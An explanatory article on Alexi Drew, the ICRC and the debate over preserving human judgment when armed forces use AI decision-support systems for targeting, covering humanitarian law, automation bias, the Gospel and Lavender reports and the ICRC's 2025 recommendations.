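# Alexi Drew, the ICRC and human judgment in AI-supported military targeting

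## Who Alexi Drew is and how AI supports targeting decisions

Alexi Drew is a technology and security specialist who has worked as a technology policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which aids people caught up in war and promotes the law that protects them. Drew completed a doctorate at Royal Holloway, University of London, in 2018, on how states and other actors build norms about cyber capabilities. A profile at The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, lists Drew at King's College London, with research interests including disinformation, AI and lethal autonomous weapons. Williams and Drew (2020), in *Escalation by tweet*, a King's College report on social media and nuclear diplomacy, described escalation as more a web than a ladder. Drew has also advised the UK government as a member of the Cyber Technology External Advisory Group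 at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to *Alexi Drew*, an undated profile from the humanitarian research charity Elrha. Drew held the ICRC post in autumn 2023, when the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and humanitarianism at Chatham House event* quoted Drew as a technology policy adviser, but it is unclear whether Drew still holds it.

Armed forces increasingly use AI to help them decide whom and what to attack. An AI decision-support system (DSS) is software that uses AI to analyse data and give decision-makers information, predictions or recommendations. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use such software but argues that it must not replace human judgment, meaning a person's own assessment of the facts and the law in a particular attack. Drew's recorded remarks on AI in war are brief and general, and the ICRC's lawyers and military advisers make the detailed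 argument for human judgment.

### The ICRC's standing

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who are not fighting. States make this law, mostly by treaty, and the ICRC cannot add to it or force a government to accept its interpretation.

That reading still carries weight. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every member of the United Nations has joined, name the ICRC and give it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) cites a mandate to promote and strengthen IHL, and offers its legal analysis to help states negotiate new rules. The organisation also has offices in over 90 countries. In *UN Security Council*, Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, cited 160 years of battlefield experience in which ICRC delegates saw the effects of each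 new weapon first-hand. Governments also hear from the ICRC at the highest level. In November 2026 its president addressed a Security Council debate on technology and conflict, where she insisted that no technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026).

A government can disagree with the ICRC without breaking any rule, but it has to defend its own interpretation, often against an opponent or an ally that has adopted the ICRC's.

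### One target, from data to strike

Targeting means applying a capability, usually a weapon, to a person or object to achieve a military objective. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) describe it as a cycle with many stages and participants, and note that militaries have used software in it for decades. Older programs follow fixed rules. For example, a planner enters an aircraft's fuel and speed, and the program calculates its range; the same inputs always give the same answer. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets and adjust with training. The paper reviews reported uses in the US Project Maven, in Ukraine and in Gaza, where Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems drew the most attention. However, militaries disclose little about who did what in any given strike.

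*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm, describes a fictional 30-year-old man named Christo. He lives in a town from which an army has launched attacks on another country, and that country's military is watching the town.

Targeting begins with collecting data, such as satellite images, phone records, social media posts and footage from hacked street cameras. A decision-support system (DSS) can store, sort and translate far more of this than analysts could read. People still decide what to collect and about whom, and those choices affect every later step, since a closely watched town will yield more suspects than an unwatched one. The data may also be wrong, because sensors fail and an enemy can plant false signals.

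The next step is detection. Algorithms compare satellite images over time and flag changes. In a month they have flagged twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The military draws a virtual boundary around the building so that the software tracks the phone of anyone who enters, which dozens of people do every day. An analyst has to decide which of these visits deserve a closer look, and whether the trucks are unusual at all.

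One phone inside the boundary sends a text message. The system intercepts and translates it, and the phrase "launching soon" triggers an emergency procedure. The analyst does not speak the local dialect, and the duty translator is away. Telecoms records link the SIM card to Christo. A scoring system then rates residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, and treats anyone who scores 7 or above as a member. Christo scores 7. The analyst formally makes the identification and has three minutes to review the evidence, which consists of some posts that may endorse the opposing army, six calls to its members in two weeks, three trips near one of its bases, and social media contacts, a fifth to a third of whom belong to it. The analyst reviews part of the list and confirms the rating.

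Much of the judgment in this step came before the analyst started work, when somebody chose seven as the threshold. With a threshold of six, the military would miss fewer soldiers but mark more civilians as soldiers, and with eight it would do the reverse. Setting the threshold is therefore a choice about whose lives to put at risk. A shopkeeper in a garrison town might also phone soldiers six times in a fortnight.

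The system now writes an intelligence report, and unit command signs off and sends a surveillance drone. Software analysing the drone's video feed picks out trucks, crates and four people, whom it classes as men of military age based on their size and gait. The analyst infers that the crates hold weapons and recommends a strike before the convoy leaves. This recommendation is a target nomination, a proposal to consider a person or object for attack, which a human may approve or reject.

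A military that applies IHL would then assess whether the proposal is lawful and estimate the likely harm to civilians, often called collateral damage. A DSS can model the blast of different weapons, map nearby homes and clinics, and estimate from phone data how many people are in the street. A legal adviser can check whether the evidence supports the label "military objective". The commander has to decide whether to rely on the estimate and whether the law permits the expected harm.

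The commander decides whether to approve the strike, refuse it or send the file back for more information. If the commander approves, a DSS may suggest which aircraft and weapon to use and when to strike. The crew or operator who carries out the strike must still watch for changes, such as a bus pulling up beside the trucks, and break off if necessary.

The review comes after the strike. Software can compare before-and-after images and list what the weapon destroyed, but only people can decide whether the target was the right one, who the dead were and whether the military must investigate. They also decide what goes back into the database. If reviewers record the four dead as fighters because the system had nominated them, they log a possible error as a confirmed success, and that record may become training data for later scores.

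### The difference from an autonomous weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its user may limit where and when it operates, but nobody reviews the particular truck or person it will hit. The ICRC (2021) objected to such weapons because users have difficulty anticipating and limiting their effects, which it regards as a loss of human control and judgment over force. With a decision support system (DSS), a person receives a proposal about a specific target, such as a convoy on a road, and can reject it.

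According to the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, the type of program that controls a weapon could equally advise people on targets. Since the software may be identical, the whole difference lies in the human decision between output and strike, and the value of that decision varies. Suppose that Christo's analyst spends a month confirming every profile with a score of seven or more. If the system had passed its results straight to an armed drone instead, the list of people attacked would have been the same. The analyst's presence would have protected no one, although it would still matter to a court looking for somebody to hold responsible.

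Nadibaidze and her co-authors are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens the human role, when in some settings people may stop thinking critically about what they approve. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC said that commanders may use these tools and that well-designed ones may reduce civilian harm, but that the tools must support human decision-making and not hinder or replace it. The campaign group Article 36 goes further in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, calling on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until new international rules exist. It wants those rules to prevent such systems from becoming the primary basis for life-and-death decisions.

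The two positions differ on what to do in the meantime. The ICRC's test allows the use of a decision support system today if its users actually make the decisions. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because the log entry is the same whether a user considered an approval carefully or gave it by reflex.

### What a commander must decide under the law

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI names distinction, proportionality and precautions as three rules that govern any use of force, with or without AI. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out all three. The United States and Israel have not joined this treaty but accept the basic rules as customary law. Each rule involves questions of fact, which a DSS may help answer, and questions of value, which more data will not settle.

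Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A building or vehicle becomes a military objective when it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In Christo's case, the factual questions are whether he belongs to the opposing army or is taking part in an attack, and what is in the crates. None of these can be settled by the label "military-aged male", since most men of that age in most towns are civilians. Under the treaty, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no percentage at which doubt ends. A commander who treats a score of seven as sufficient has decided where that point is, knowingly or not.

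Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose the crates do hold rockets, and a DSS predicts that a strike would kill three passers-by. That is a factual forecast and may be accurate. How much losing the rockets would weaken the enemy is also a factual forecast, though usually a rougher one. Whether three deaths are excessive for that gain is a value judgment, and no treaty specifies how many deaths a given military gain can justify. A programmer could set the system to mark strikes as acceptable below a fixed number of civilian deaths, but then someone who knew nothing about this street would be making the judgment. Lawyers assess the decision by what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, whatever the outcome.

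Commanders also have a duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. These include choosing a weapon or a time of day that endangers fewer people, warning civilians where circumstances permit, and cancelling an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military. A DSS can help, for instance by showing that the same convoy will pass through open country in twenty minutes. The commander has to judge what is feasible, such as whether someone could find another translator or the drone could follow the trucks. The reason for the three-minute limit also matters, because there may be no time for more checks if the enemy is about to fire, but the commander could have waited if the limit comes only from the military's own procedure.

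According to the ICRC, humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, so a commander accused of wrongdoing cannot use an AI system's score as a defence.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion, opacity and tempo

Four terms recur in the debate about whether people can exercise this judgment with a DSS in front of them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Christo's analyst shows it by confirming the rating before reading all the items. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, the tendency to reject or discount a machine's output even when it is reliable. An officer who has seen a system raise two false alarms might ignore its third, correct warning that families are sheltering in the building next to a target. Both tendencies can kill civilians, and training that only teaches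 people to distrust the machine may replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

Opacity is the difficulty of finding out why a system produced a given output. The system in the Airwars story logs the phone calls, posts and journeys behind Christo's score. A reviewer can check each of these items and still be unable to check the score, because the log does not show how much each item counted or whether the score would still have been six without the posts that the software may have mistranslated.

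Tempo is the speed at which a force makes decisions and acts on them. Armed forces value it because the side that decides faster can act before the other has reacted. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023), written by a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, critically examines two supposed benefits of AI, faster tempo and reduced civilian harm. A legal adviser with ten nominations to review in a ten-hour shift has an hour for each. If a DSS raises the number to two hundred and the staff stays the same, the adviser has three minutes for each.

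## Up to 2023: Drew's public statements and the ICRC's first warnings

The ICRC called for a "human-centred approach" to military AI in its 2019 paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, which its journal later republished. The approach starts from the people a system may harm and from those who use it or order its use, who must still obey the law.

Autonomous weapons were the more urgent worry at the time. The ICRC feared that software for automatic target recognition, which picks out objects such as tanks in sensor data, would make weapons less predictable and that nobody could explain their errors or rule out bias. But it asked for human control and judgment over any decision with serious consequences for people's lives, including decisions in which AI only gives advice. It also thought that software that collects and analyses information faster and more widely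 could help people make decisions that endanger fewer civilians.

The ICRC's director-general, Robert Mardini, repeated the warning in an interview published in July 2023 (ICRC, 2023). He named military decision-making alongside autonomous weapons as a use of AI that could put both civilians and combatants at significant risk, and he rejected delegating life-and-death decisions to "machines or algorithms". The ICRC had held expert workshops on decision support in November 2022, but the interview did not cover the reasons behind the warning. Stewart and Hinds explained them in October 2023 in "Algorithms of war", on the ICRC's law and policy blog. Stewart is a former New Zealand Army officer, and Hinds served as a reservist in the Australian Army.

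### Would better information protect civilians?

Stewart and Hinds begin with how a DSS could help commanders gather information. The law obliges commanders to base their decisions on information from all the sources available to them at the time. In cities, the ICRC recommends including open sources such as the internet, where residents may have posted that they are sheltering in a school. No staff could read everything online before an attack, but a DSS might find such a post.

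The output of a DSS may be wrong in ways its user cannot see. The data may be biased, corrupted or false, and an enemy may tamper with the system so that, for example, it classes school buses as military vehicles. Stewart and Hinds therefore want users to check every output against other sources. Careful officers already do this with an informant's tip, but they can also ask the informant how he knows. With a DSS, they may find it extremely difficult or even impossible to verify an output.

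Errors can also build on each other when one program's output feeds the next. A mistranslated text message might raise a man's score, and the score might lead another program to treat the trucks he visits as military. If each of three programs is right nine times in ten and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 73 per cent of cases. The person at the end of the chain sees one result and may be unable to tell which step went wrong.

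Stewart and Hinds cite, as evidence of unpredictability, a test in which the success rate of GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, on a mathematical problem fell from 83.6 to 35.2 per cent in three months. The example is weaker than it looks because the testers compared two versions of the model. The result mainly shows the risk of installing updates without testing them, and an army could keep using a version it had tested. AI has also become far better at mathematics since then. The objection about data holds up better today, because even an excellent system will give a commander misleading results if someone has fed it false reports.

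Their other objection is that a DSS can strongly influence the person making the decision, especially under time pressure. Stewart and Hinds point to a medical study in which false AI outputs made experienced radiologists less accurate. They also cite the US Patriot air-defence system, which in 2003 twice fired at friendly aircraft after misclassifying them as incoming missiles. Investigators found that one of the main failings was that the military had trained operators to trust the software.

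The Patriot case shows that an army can teach automation bias, so better training might also reduce it. However, a Patriot crew has seconds to react to what may be a missile, while a commander reviewing a target nomination often has longer. The radiologists had more time but were not under fire. Stewart and Hinds offer no figures from the wartime use of a DSS, so their examples show that skilled people can defer to a faulty machine, but not how often commanders do. In 2026, the ICRC still listed over-reliance among the main risks of these systems.

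Stewart and Hinds do not reject the technology. They mention tools designed to protect civilians, such as software that alerts troops to civilians nearby or recognises the red cross and other protective emblems. They conclude that a DSS "should inform but cannot displace human judgment" in decisions that put people's lives and dignity at risk. To support this, they quote the US Defense Department's law of war manual, under which persons, not weapons, must comply with the law, and Chinese ethical norms that make humans ultimately responsible for AI.

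The two rivals' agreement covers who is responsible for a decision, but not how much thought that person must give it.

### The case for slowing down

According to Stewart and Hinds, the most cited reason for using a DSS is probably that it lets a force operate faster than its opponent. Some advocates argue that this speed could also help civilians, because if software shortens the slow preparatory steps, the commander has more time to watch and wait before firing, which armies call tactical patience.

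Stewart and Hinds reply that this oversimplifies targeting, because people need time at every stage, not only before the final decision. Software also can't speed up some of the information gathering, because commanders need to know about things that take time to happen. Militaries study the "pattern of life" around a possible target, meaning who comes and goes, at what hours, and how crowded the area gets. To find out whether children play in a yard after school, someone has to be watching it then.

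Stewart and Hinds use the example of the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians during the evacuation. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, said afterwards that his forces had lacked "the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Stewart and Hinds argue that older footage could not have made up for this, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people in Kabul behaved. A program that predicted behaviour from past patterns would have had the same problem.

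The case does not fit their argument perfectly, because extra time helps most when someone uses it to look for evidence against the first impression. US forces had followed the car for about eight hours and interpreted its driver's ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing. Another day of watching might have exposed the mistake or given the analysts more errands to misinterpret.

Officers also need time to understand a plan. When they draw it up themselves, they have to study the enemy, the terrain and the civilians in the area, and they know why they rejected the alternatives. Stewart and Hinds quote Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. An officer who receives a finished plan from a decision support system (DSS) has skipped this work and may not realise that the plan stops making sense once a market opens on the route. Stewart and Hinds add that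 automated aids can make users less alert, and they connect this to the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

Waiting can also create choices. Other units can get into position, which may allow a plan that puts fewer civilians at risk. The commander can warn residents, who can then take shelter, stock up on food and water, or leave. The commander may also find a way to de-escalate, or decide not to use force at all.

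### The military reply

A commander could answer that delay can also kill people. If a rocket crew is setting up within range of a town, ten more minutes of study may lead to more deaths than a hasty strike would. Soldiers pinned down by gunfire cannot wait to establish a pattern of life. Even the Kabul strike can support this argument. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed about 170 Afghans and 13 US service members, and US forces believed another attack was imminent. If they had been right about the car, waiting to strike it would have been fatal.

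Stewart and Hinds do not answer this directly, but they quote military doctrine that comes close to a concession. According to the doctrine, there is "little excuse" for inadequate planning if time is available and acting faster brings no advantage. In combat, one or both conditions often fail. Their argument is therefore strongest for attacks planned in advance, such as a strike on a depot that will still be there next week, and weakest when the enemy is about to fire. In the many cases in between, the commander has to judge how urgent the threat is, often from the same data that was used to nominate the target.

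The second part of the reply is that better information can improve precautions. Harper (2024), in *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?*, writes that advocates of military AI point to human error and people's reliance on mental shortcuts. They argue that new technology can reduce civilian suffering through more precise targeting and greater compliance with the law. Harper also gives the counter-argument that AI-enabled decisions can be as bad as human ones or worse.

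The advocates have a good point about observation. A DSS cannot shorten the time it takes to observe a pattern of life, but it might monitor twenty houses at once where a team of analysts could monitor two. It might also detect a family walking towards the target in time for the crew to call off the attack. The law requires all feasible precautions, so a force with such tools may have to take precautions that a force without them could not.

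Much then depends on how a force uses the time it saves. Its staff could check each target file more carefully, or they could prepare more files and leave the legal advisers only minutes for each. Commanders make this choice, and a force that bought the system to outpace its enemy has a strong reason to prefer more files. Stewart and Hinds give no evidence of what armies do, and their warning depends on the assumption that most would prepare more files.

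### Drew at the Chatham House event

On 30 October 2023, six days after "Algorithms of war" appeared, Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, held a discussion on AI in conflict. The ICRC and the British Computer Society, a professional body for computing, co-organised the event. The UK government hosted its AI Safety Summit the same week. Participants from universities, humanitarian organisations, government, civil society and technology companies discussed how the international community could protect people caught in war from the dangers of AI, and how humanitarian organisations might use the technology.

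After the event, Drew told the ICRC's writers that the aim had been to gather people with "a range of views on AI and its use in conflict settings". Drew said that hearing diverse opinions helps people understand each other's positions, which can lead to collaboration and progress, and that the discussion was a useful way to outline the challenges. Speaking for the ICRC, Drew called it vital that discussions at the summit and afterwards "consider the plight of people in conflict zones". Drew hoped the ICRC's contributions would make humanitarian law and humanitarian concerns part of the conversation.

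These remarks are about whose interests a debate on AI should consider. Drew did not say what a commander should do with a decision-support system or what rules states should adopt.

The ICRC's unsigned article on the event also contains a stronger statement, that military technology and AI are developing at "incredible speed", in some cases faster than states and others can agree on rules to govern them. That sentence is not attributed to Drew. Mardini had said the same thing almost word for word in the July interview, and had called it concerning. Mardini had also looked forward to contributing to "these critical discussions" so that humanitarian law would be part of the conversation, which is very close to Drew's closing remark. Drew was probably repeating an agreed message, as advisers to large organisations often do, so the quotations are weak evidence of Drew's personal views.

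### Drew's other work

The Chatham House remarks are Drew's only known public statement on military AI. Drew's Elrha profile lists an interest in the ethical, legal and social implications of AI, cybersecurity and the governance of online platforms. According to the profile, Drew also advises on international norms for such technologies and on their role in preventing conflict. The profile includes no position on any of these subjects.

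Drew's most substantial work on technology and conflict is a 2020 report on Twitter, written with Heather Williams. They examined how leaders used the platform during recent crises, some involving nuclear-armed states. They found that officials' tweets could give foreign governments more insight into American decision-making, but could also confuse an adversary and give it reasons to escalate. According to King's College London's *Twitter Escalation*, the wider project included a workshop with experts from countries such as Russia, China and the United States, and a crisis simulation with three groups of master's students.

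The report concluded that the United States was more vulnerable than its adversaries to disinformation on Twitter. Williams and Drew advised the US government to agree on an interagency plan before a crisis and to build resilience to disinformation. During a crisis, they wanted leaders to stop tweeting and rely on coordinated messages. News coverage such as Axios' *Tweeting our way to a nuclear war* (2020) stressed that Twitter's speed and informality invite misunderstandings.

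This advice is somewhat similar to that of Stewart and Hinds, who also ask people to give up speed when a misjudgment could kill. But a leader's public message is very different from a target nomination, and Drew has not publicly connected the two. Williams turned to military AI the following year. In evidence to the UK Parliament, Favaro and Williams (2021) urged NATO members to commit to keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take part in nuclear decisions. Drew did not sign that evidence, and no known article, talk or interview by Drew directly addresses automation bias, opacity or targeting.

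## 2024 and 2025: the ICRC's case for human judgment and its critics

In March 2024 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for humanitarian law and human rights, published *Artificial intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making*, a report on two expert workshops they had held in November 2022. In presenting it, the organisers noted that legal and policy debate had concentrated on autonomous weapons for a decade, although armed forces use AI much more broadly. The report covers what the experts discussed and does not necessarily state the ICRC's views. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, cites this record of expert discussion, rather than an experiment, as direct support for its claim that automation bias is especially strong under stress.

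### How a DSS can weaken a legal assessment

In August 2024, Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, made the argument most fully in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*. They start from the same principle as Stewart and Hinds, that an AI system's output may inform a person's legal judgment but must not replace it.

Machine learning makes this condition harder to meet. A learning system selects and ranks data points without human intervention, so the officer sees a selection that nobody made deliberately. Because the system is opaque, the officer also has difficulty recognising a wrong output.

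Opacity also makes cross-checking less useful. Suppose Christo's score of seven depends mostly on his six phone calls to soldiers. An analyst who finds the six calls in the call records may think two independent sources agree, when the score is based mostly on those same calls. To notice this, the analyst would have to know how much the calls counted towards the score.

A second problem is poor data. A learning system needs examples that resemble the situation where people use it, but war is volatile and each side tries to deceive the other. The ICRC added in 2025 that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts, because both sides change their behaviour to surprise each other. Civilians also change their behaviour, as the people of Kabul did in August 2021.

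Even with good data, AI would not suit every task. According to Zhou and Greipl, AI performs well when people can express a goal mathematically, as in choosing a weapon or positioning forces. The assessments that IHL requires, however, depend on context and do not convert into formulas.

Careful reviewers could catch many of the resulting errors, but automation bias makes careful review less likely, especially when time is short. Zhou and Greipl warn that someone may then act as a "human rubber stamp", launching an attack because of a system's output without assessing whether the attack is lawful.

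The argument shows how errors could get past a reviewer, but not how often they do. It also applies less when the user can easily check the system's output. If software marks a tank in a photograph, the user can look at the photograph, but there is no such check on a prediction, drawn from hundreds of phone records, that a man is dangerous. Zhou and Greipl make a similar distinction, urging particular caution with systems that recommend a course of action or predict the risk that a person poses.

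They propose limits on design and use. Users should be able to understand an output, question it and compare it with data from another source, and they should have enough time to do so. Armed forces may need to confine a DSS to defined tasks or settings, restrict systems that keep learning during use, and keep all such tools out of nuclear command. States should also review the legality of any DSS that contributes to decisions on force.

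Zhou and Greipl also see benefits. A DSS could map how a town's infrastructure connects, so that planners know which hospital would lose its water if they bombed a pumping station. However, no DSS can fix a targeting policy that already breaks the law, and it would only help the force apply that policy faster and more widely.

### The 2025 recommendations to states

The UN General Assembly had asked in December 2024 for views on military AI. The ICRC replied with a submission whose annex contains 16 preliminary recommendations on DSS:

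1. Preserve human control and judgment in decisions that put people's life, liberty or dignity at risk.
2. Design interfaces that do not overwhelm users and that let them challenge an output.
3. Use reliable data that represent the area of operations, including its civilians.
4. Reduce bias related to gender, race, ethnicity, disability and similar traits.
5. Test systems in realistic conditions, with civilians, enemy deception and users prone to automation bias.
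6. Test again after a change in purpose or function, or after disappointing results in the field.
7. Conduct legal reviews that consider how users behave as well as how the software works.
8. Invest in DSS that protect civilians.
9. Ask first whether to use a DSS at all, and never use one in nuclear command and control.
10. Never feed DSS outputs directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.
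11. Write doctrine and procedures for lawful use.
12. Train users on the particular system, its weaknesses and their own tendency to trust it.
13. Check outputs against all other reasonably available information, and never make them the sole basis for a legal assessment.
14. Keep direct contact with detainees when a DSS supports detention.
15. Consider slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation.
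16. Review each use afterwards, and suspend a system with serious problems until someone has fixed and retested it.

The ICRC writes "must" about nuclear command, autonomous attacks on people and the use of other sources, but on tempo it says only that armed forces "should consider" how to maintain tactical patience. It sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of nominations per reviewer. A single figure would hardly suit both a rocket crew about to fire and a depot that will still be there next week. Without one, though, a force can claim to follow the recommendation while spending very little time on each nomination.

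The ICRC also asks for less here than on autonomous weapons, for which it wants a binding treaty. For other military uses of AI, it leaves open whether states should adopt new law, operational guidance or policy. Its representative Horowitz told The National (2025) that retaining human control and judgment in DSS was at "the top of our priorities". In June 2025 the UN Secretary-General summarised states' submissions in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). The summary did not change any state's position, so it committed none of them to the ICRC's list.

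### An invented example of errors and volume

Suppose that a DSS nominates 100 people for attack and that 10 of the nominations are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors let 2 through. Reviewers who catch 20 per cent let 8 through. If the system nominates 1,000 people and all the rates stay the same, the first team lets 20 errors through and the second lets 80 through. All of these figures are invented, but the formula is general:

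errors that pass = nominations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

For the first team, that is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20. The team performs as well as before in percentage terms, but ten times as many people face attack by mistake.

The catch rate may also fall as volume rises, because the same staff has less time for each file. A reviewer who finds that nine out of ten nominations are correct may come to expect the next one to be correct, especially late in a long shift. Questioning a file also delays all the files behind it, and superiors will notice that delay sooner than an undetected error. If a tenfold rise in volume reduced the catch rate from 80 to 20 per cent, the number of missed errors would rise from 2 to 80.

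The example leaves out how often people would make mistakes without the software. If analysts working alone wrongly nominated 20 people out of 100 and reviewers caught the same share of errors, the DSS would halve the number of mistakes for the same number of nominations. An army could lose that gain by striking more targets.

### Gospel and Lavender

Press reports on Israel's war in Gaza give real, though disputed, figures for this problem. The Gospel system nominates mainly buildings and other sites, while the Lavender system rates people. In November 2023 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israel was using AI to generate bombing targets far faster than people could. One of his sources called the result a "mass assassination factory", according to +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*.

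*The Gospel* (Davies, McKernan and Sabbagh, 2023) describes a rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, using figures from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military. By early November 2023 the military was speaking of "more than 12,000" targets. The Israeli legal scholar Tal Mimran gave a lower estimate of the system's speed in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). He thought that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and that Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which would make the software 50 to 120 times faster. Kochavi's figures would make it about 700 times faster if it kept up its daily rate all year. Neither estimate shows how many of the targets were correct.

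In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham, in a report reprinted by Dawn, that the army had relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war. They said the army knew the system was right only about 90 per cent of the time. Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list of suspected militants reached as many as 37,000 people, according to Fortune (2024). An excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes one source who normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

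One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour per name, the list would take more than 4,600 shifts. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch only the women among them, not civilian men with high scores, so it could catch almost none of the mistakes if nearly everyone on the list was male.

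The Israeli military disputes this account. According to the AI Incident Database, it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people at home and said its rules require analysts to examine each identification independently. It had acknowledged in November that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The military says the data are only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports. Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of CNN's coverage, reports that the military also denied using AI to identify terrorists. But Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military's statement did not deny that Lavender exists.

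The military cites its rules, while the officers describe what they say they did. Both could be accurate, because a rule requiring independent examination does not guarantee that anyone has time for it. If the officers are right, the practice failed the ICRC's test even though a human approved every strike.

### Whether safeguards can make a DSS acceptable

The Lavender reports also suggest that the same software can be used under very different rules. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) notes that Israeli forces reportedly used the systems with extensive oversight before October 2023. One source said of the period afterwards, "We didn't go through them one by one". Probasco and colleagues treat this as a failure of organisational policy. They think the weaknesses of decision-support systems are not necessarily reasons to avoid them, provided that commanders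 understand the limits.

They ask commanders to consider a system's scope, its data and the way people work with it. A program that calculates what a sniper can see from a rooftop has a narrow scope, and an army can test it. Predicting an uprising is much harder, because there are few past cases and human behaviour does not follow physical laws. Presentation also matters, because a screen that shows "a 90% chance of an uprising" encourages more confidence than one that reports how often unrest followed the same indicators in the past.

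Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders decide when and where a unit may use a DSS and withdraw permission when conditions change. They also want qualified operators, frequent certification of whole units, an AI safety officer in each unit and a record of every incident. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a longer version written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), keeps these five safeguards.

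Most of this is compatible with the ICRC's recommendations, and some of it is more practical. For example, the ICRC wants trained users, and Probasco and colleagues propose an examination that an operator could fail. However, they leave more to the commander, who is also under pressure to produce targets, whereas the ICRC rules out some uses altogether and wants legal reviews before deployment. If the account of October 2023 is correct, that difference matters because the people responsible for oversight were the ones who relaxed it.

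Smaller staffs add to the pressure. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the number of targets stayed the same, each person would handle a hundred times as many.

In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer who served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, argues against relying on decision support systems to identify, select and engage targets. She warns that a system might mark a man because he once went to the same school as a fighter, or treat all ambulances as legitimate targets because fighters misused one. Developers increasingly train systems on data generated by other AI systems, which makes errors harder to trace. Published success rates may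 mislead because some systems keep changing as they take in new data. Even a low error rate would endanger thousands of civilians if a system nominated targets fast enough.

The ICRC shares most of these concerns but allows careful use of DSS. Viveros Álvarez believes that preserving human judgment in systems capable of selecting and engaging targets is currently "very difficult, if not unattainable". If that is also true of systems that only recommend targets, the ICRC allows them on a condition that no army can meet. But Viveros Álvarez does not compare DSS with analysts working without them, who also mistake acquaintances for accomplices. The objection that AI will never be perfect is weak on its own, since the law requires feasible precautions, not perfection. The argument about scale is stronger, because no team of analysts could make mistakes as fast as these systems can.

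### Updates, investors and the spread of a system

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that governance can keep up even if everyone agrees on the safeguards. Schwarz (2024), in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*, gives three reasons. First, military software changes often. Drone systems reportedly need updates every six to twelve weeks to stay effective, and Schwarz expects more complex AI systems to need them more often. Each substantial update may break something that worked before, so forces have to retest the system while fighting.

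The second reason is money. Venture capitalists have put about 130 billion dollars into military technology start-ups since 2021, according to Schwarz. They expect quick returns and bring Silicon Valley's habit of releasing a product early and fixing it later. They also pay for lobbying and hire former officials. The third reason is that once people have a system, they tend to look for new uses for it and stop asking whether they should use it. An army that bought a DSS to recognise known targets may start using it to find new suspects.

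In principle, the ICRC's recommendations address much of this. The ICRC tells users to ask first whether they should use a DSS at all, which is close to Schwarz's conclusion that governments should pay more attention to when not to use AI. It also wants developers to retest a DSS after any modification that alters its function or effects, and states to update the legal review. But if a DSS were updated every six weeks, a two-month legal review would never catch up. The force would have to fight with old software, shorten the review or skip it.

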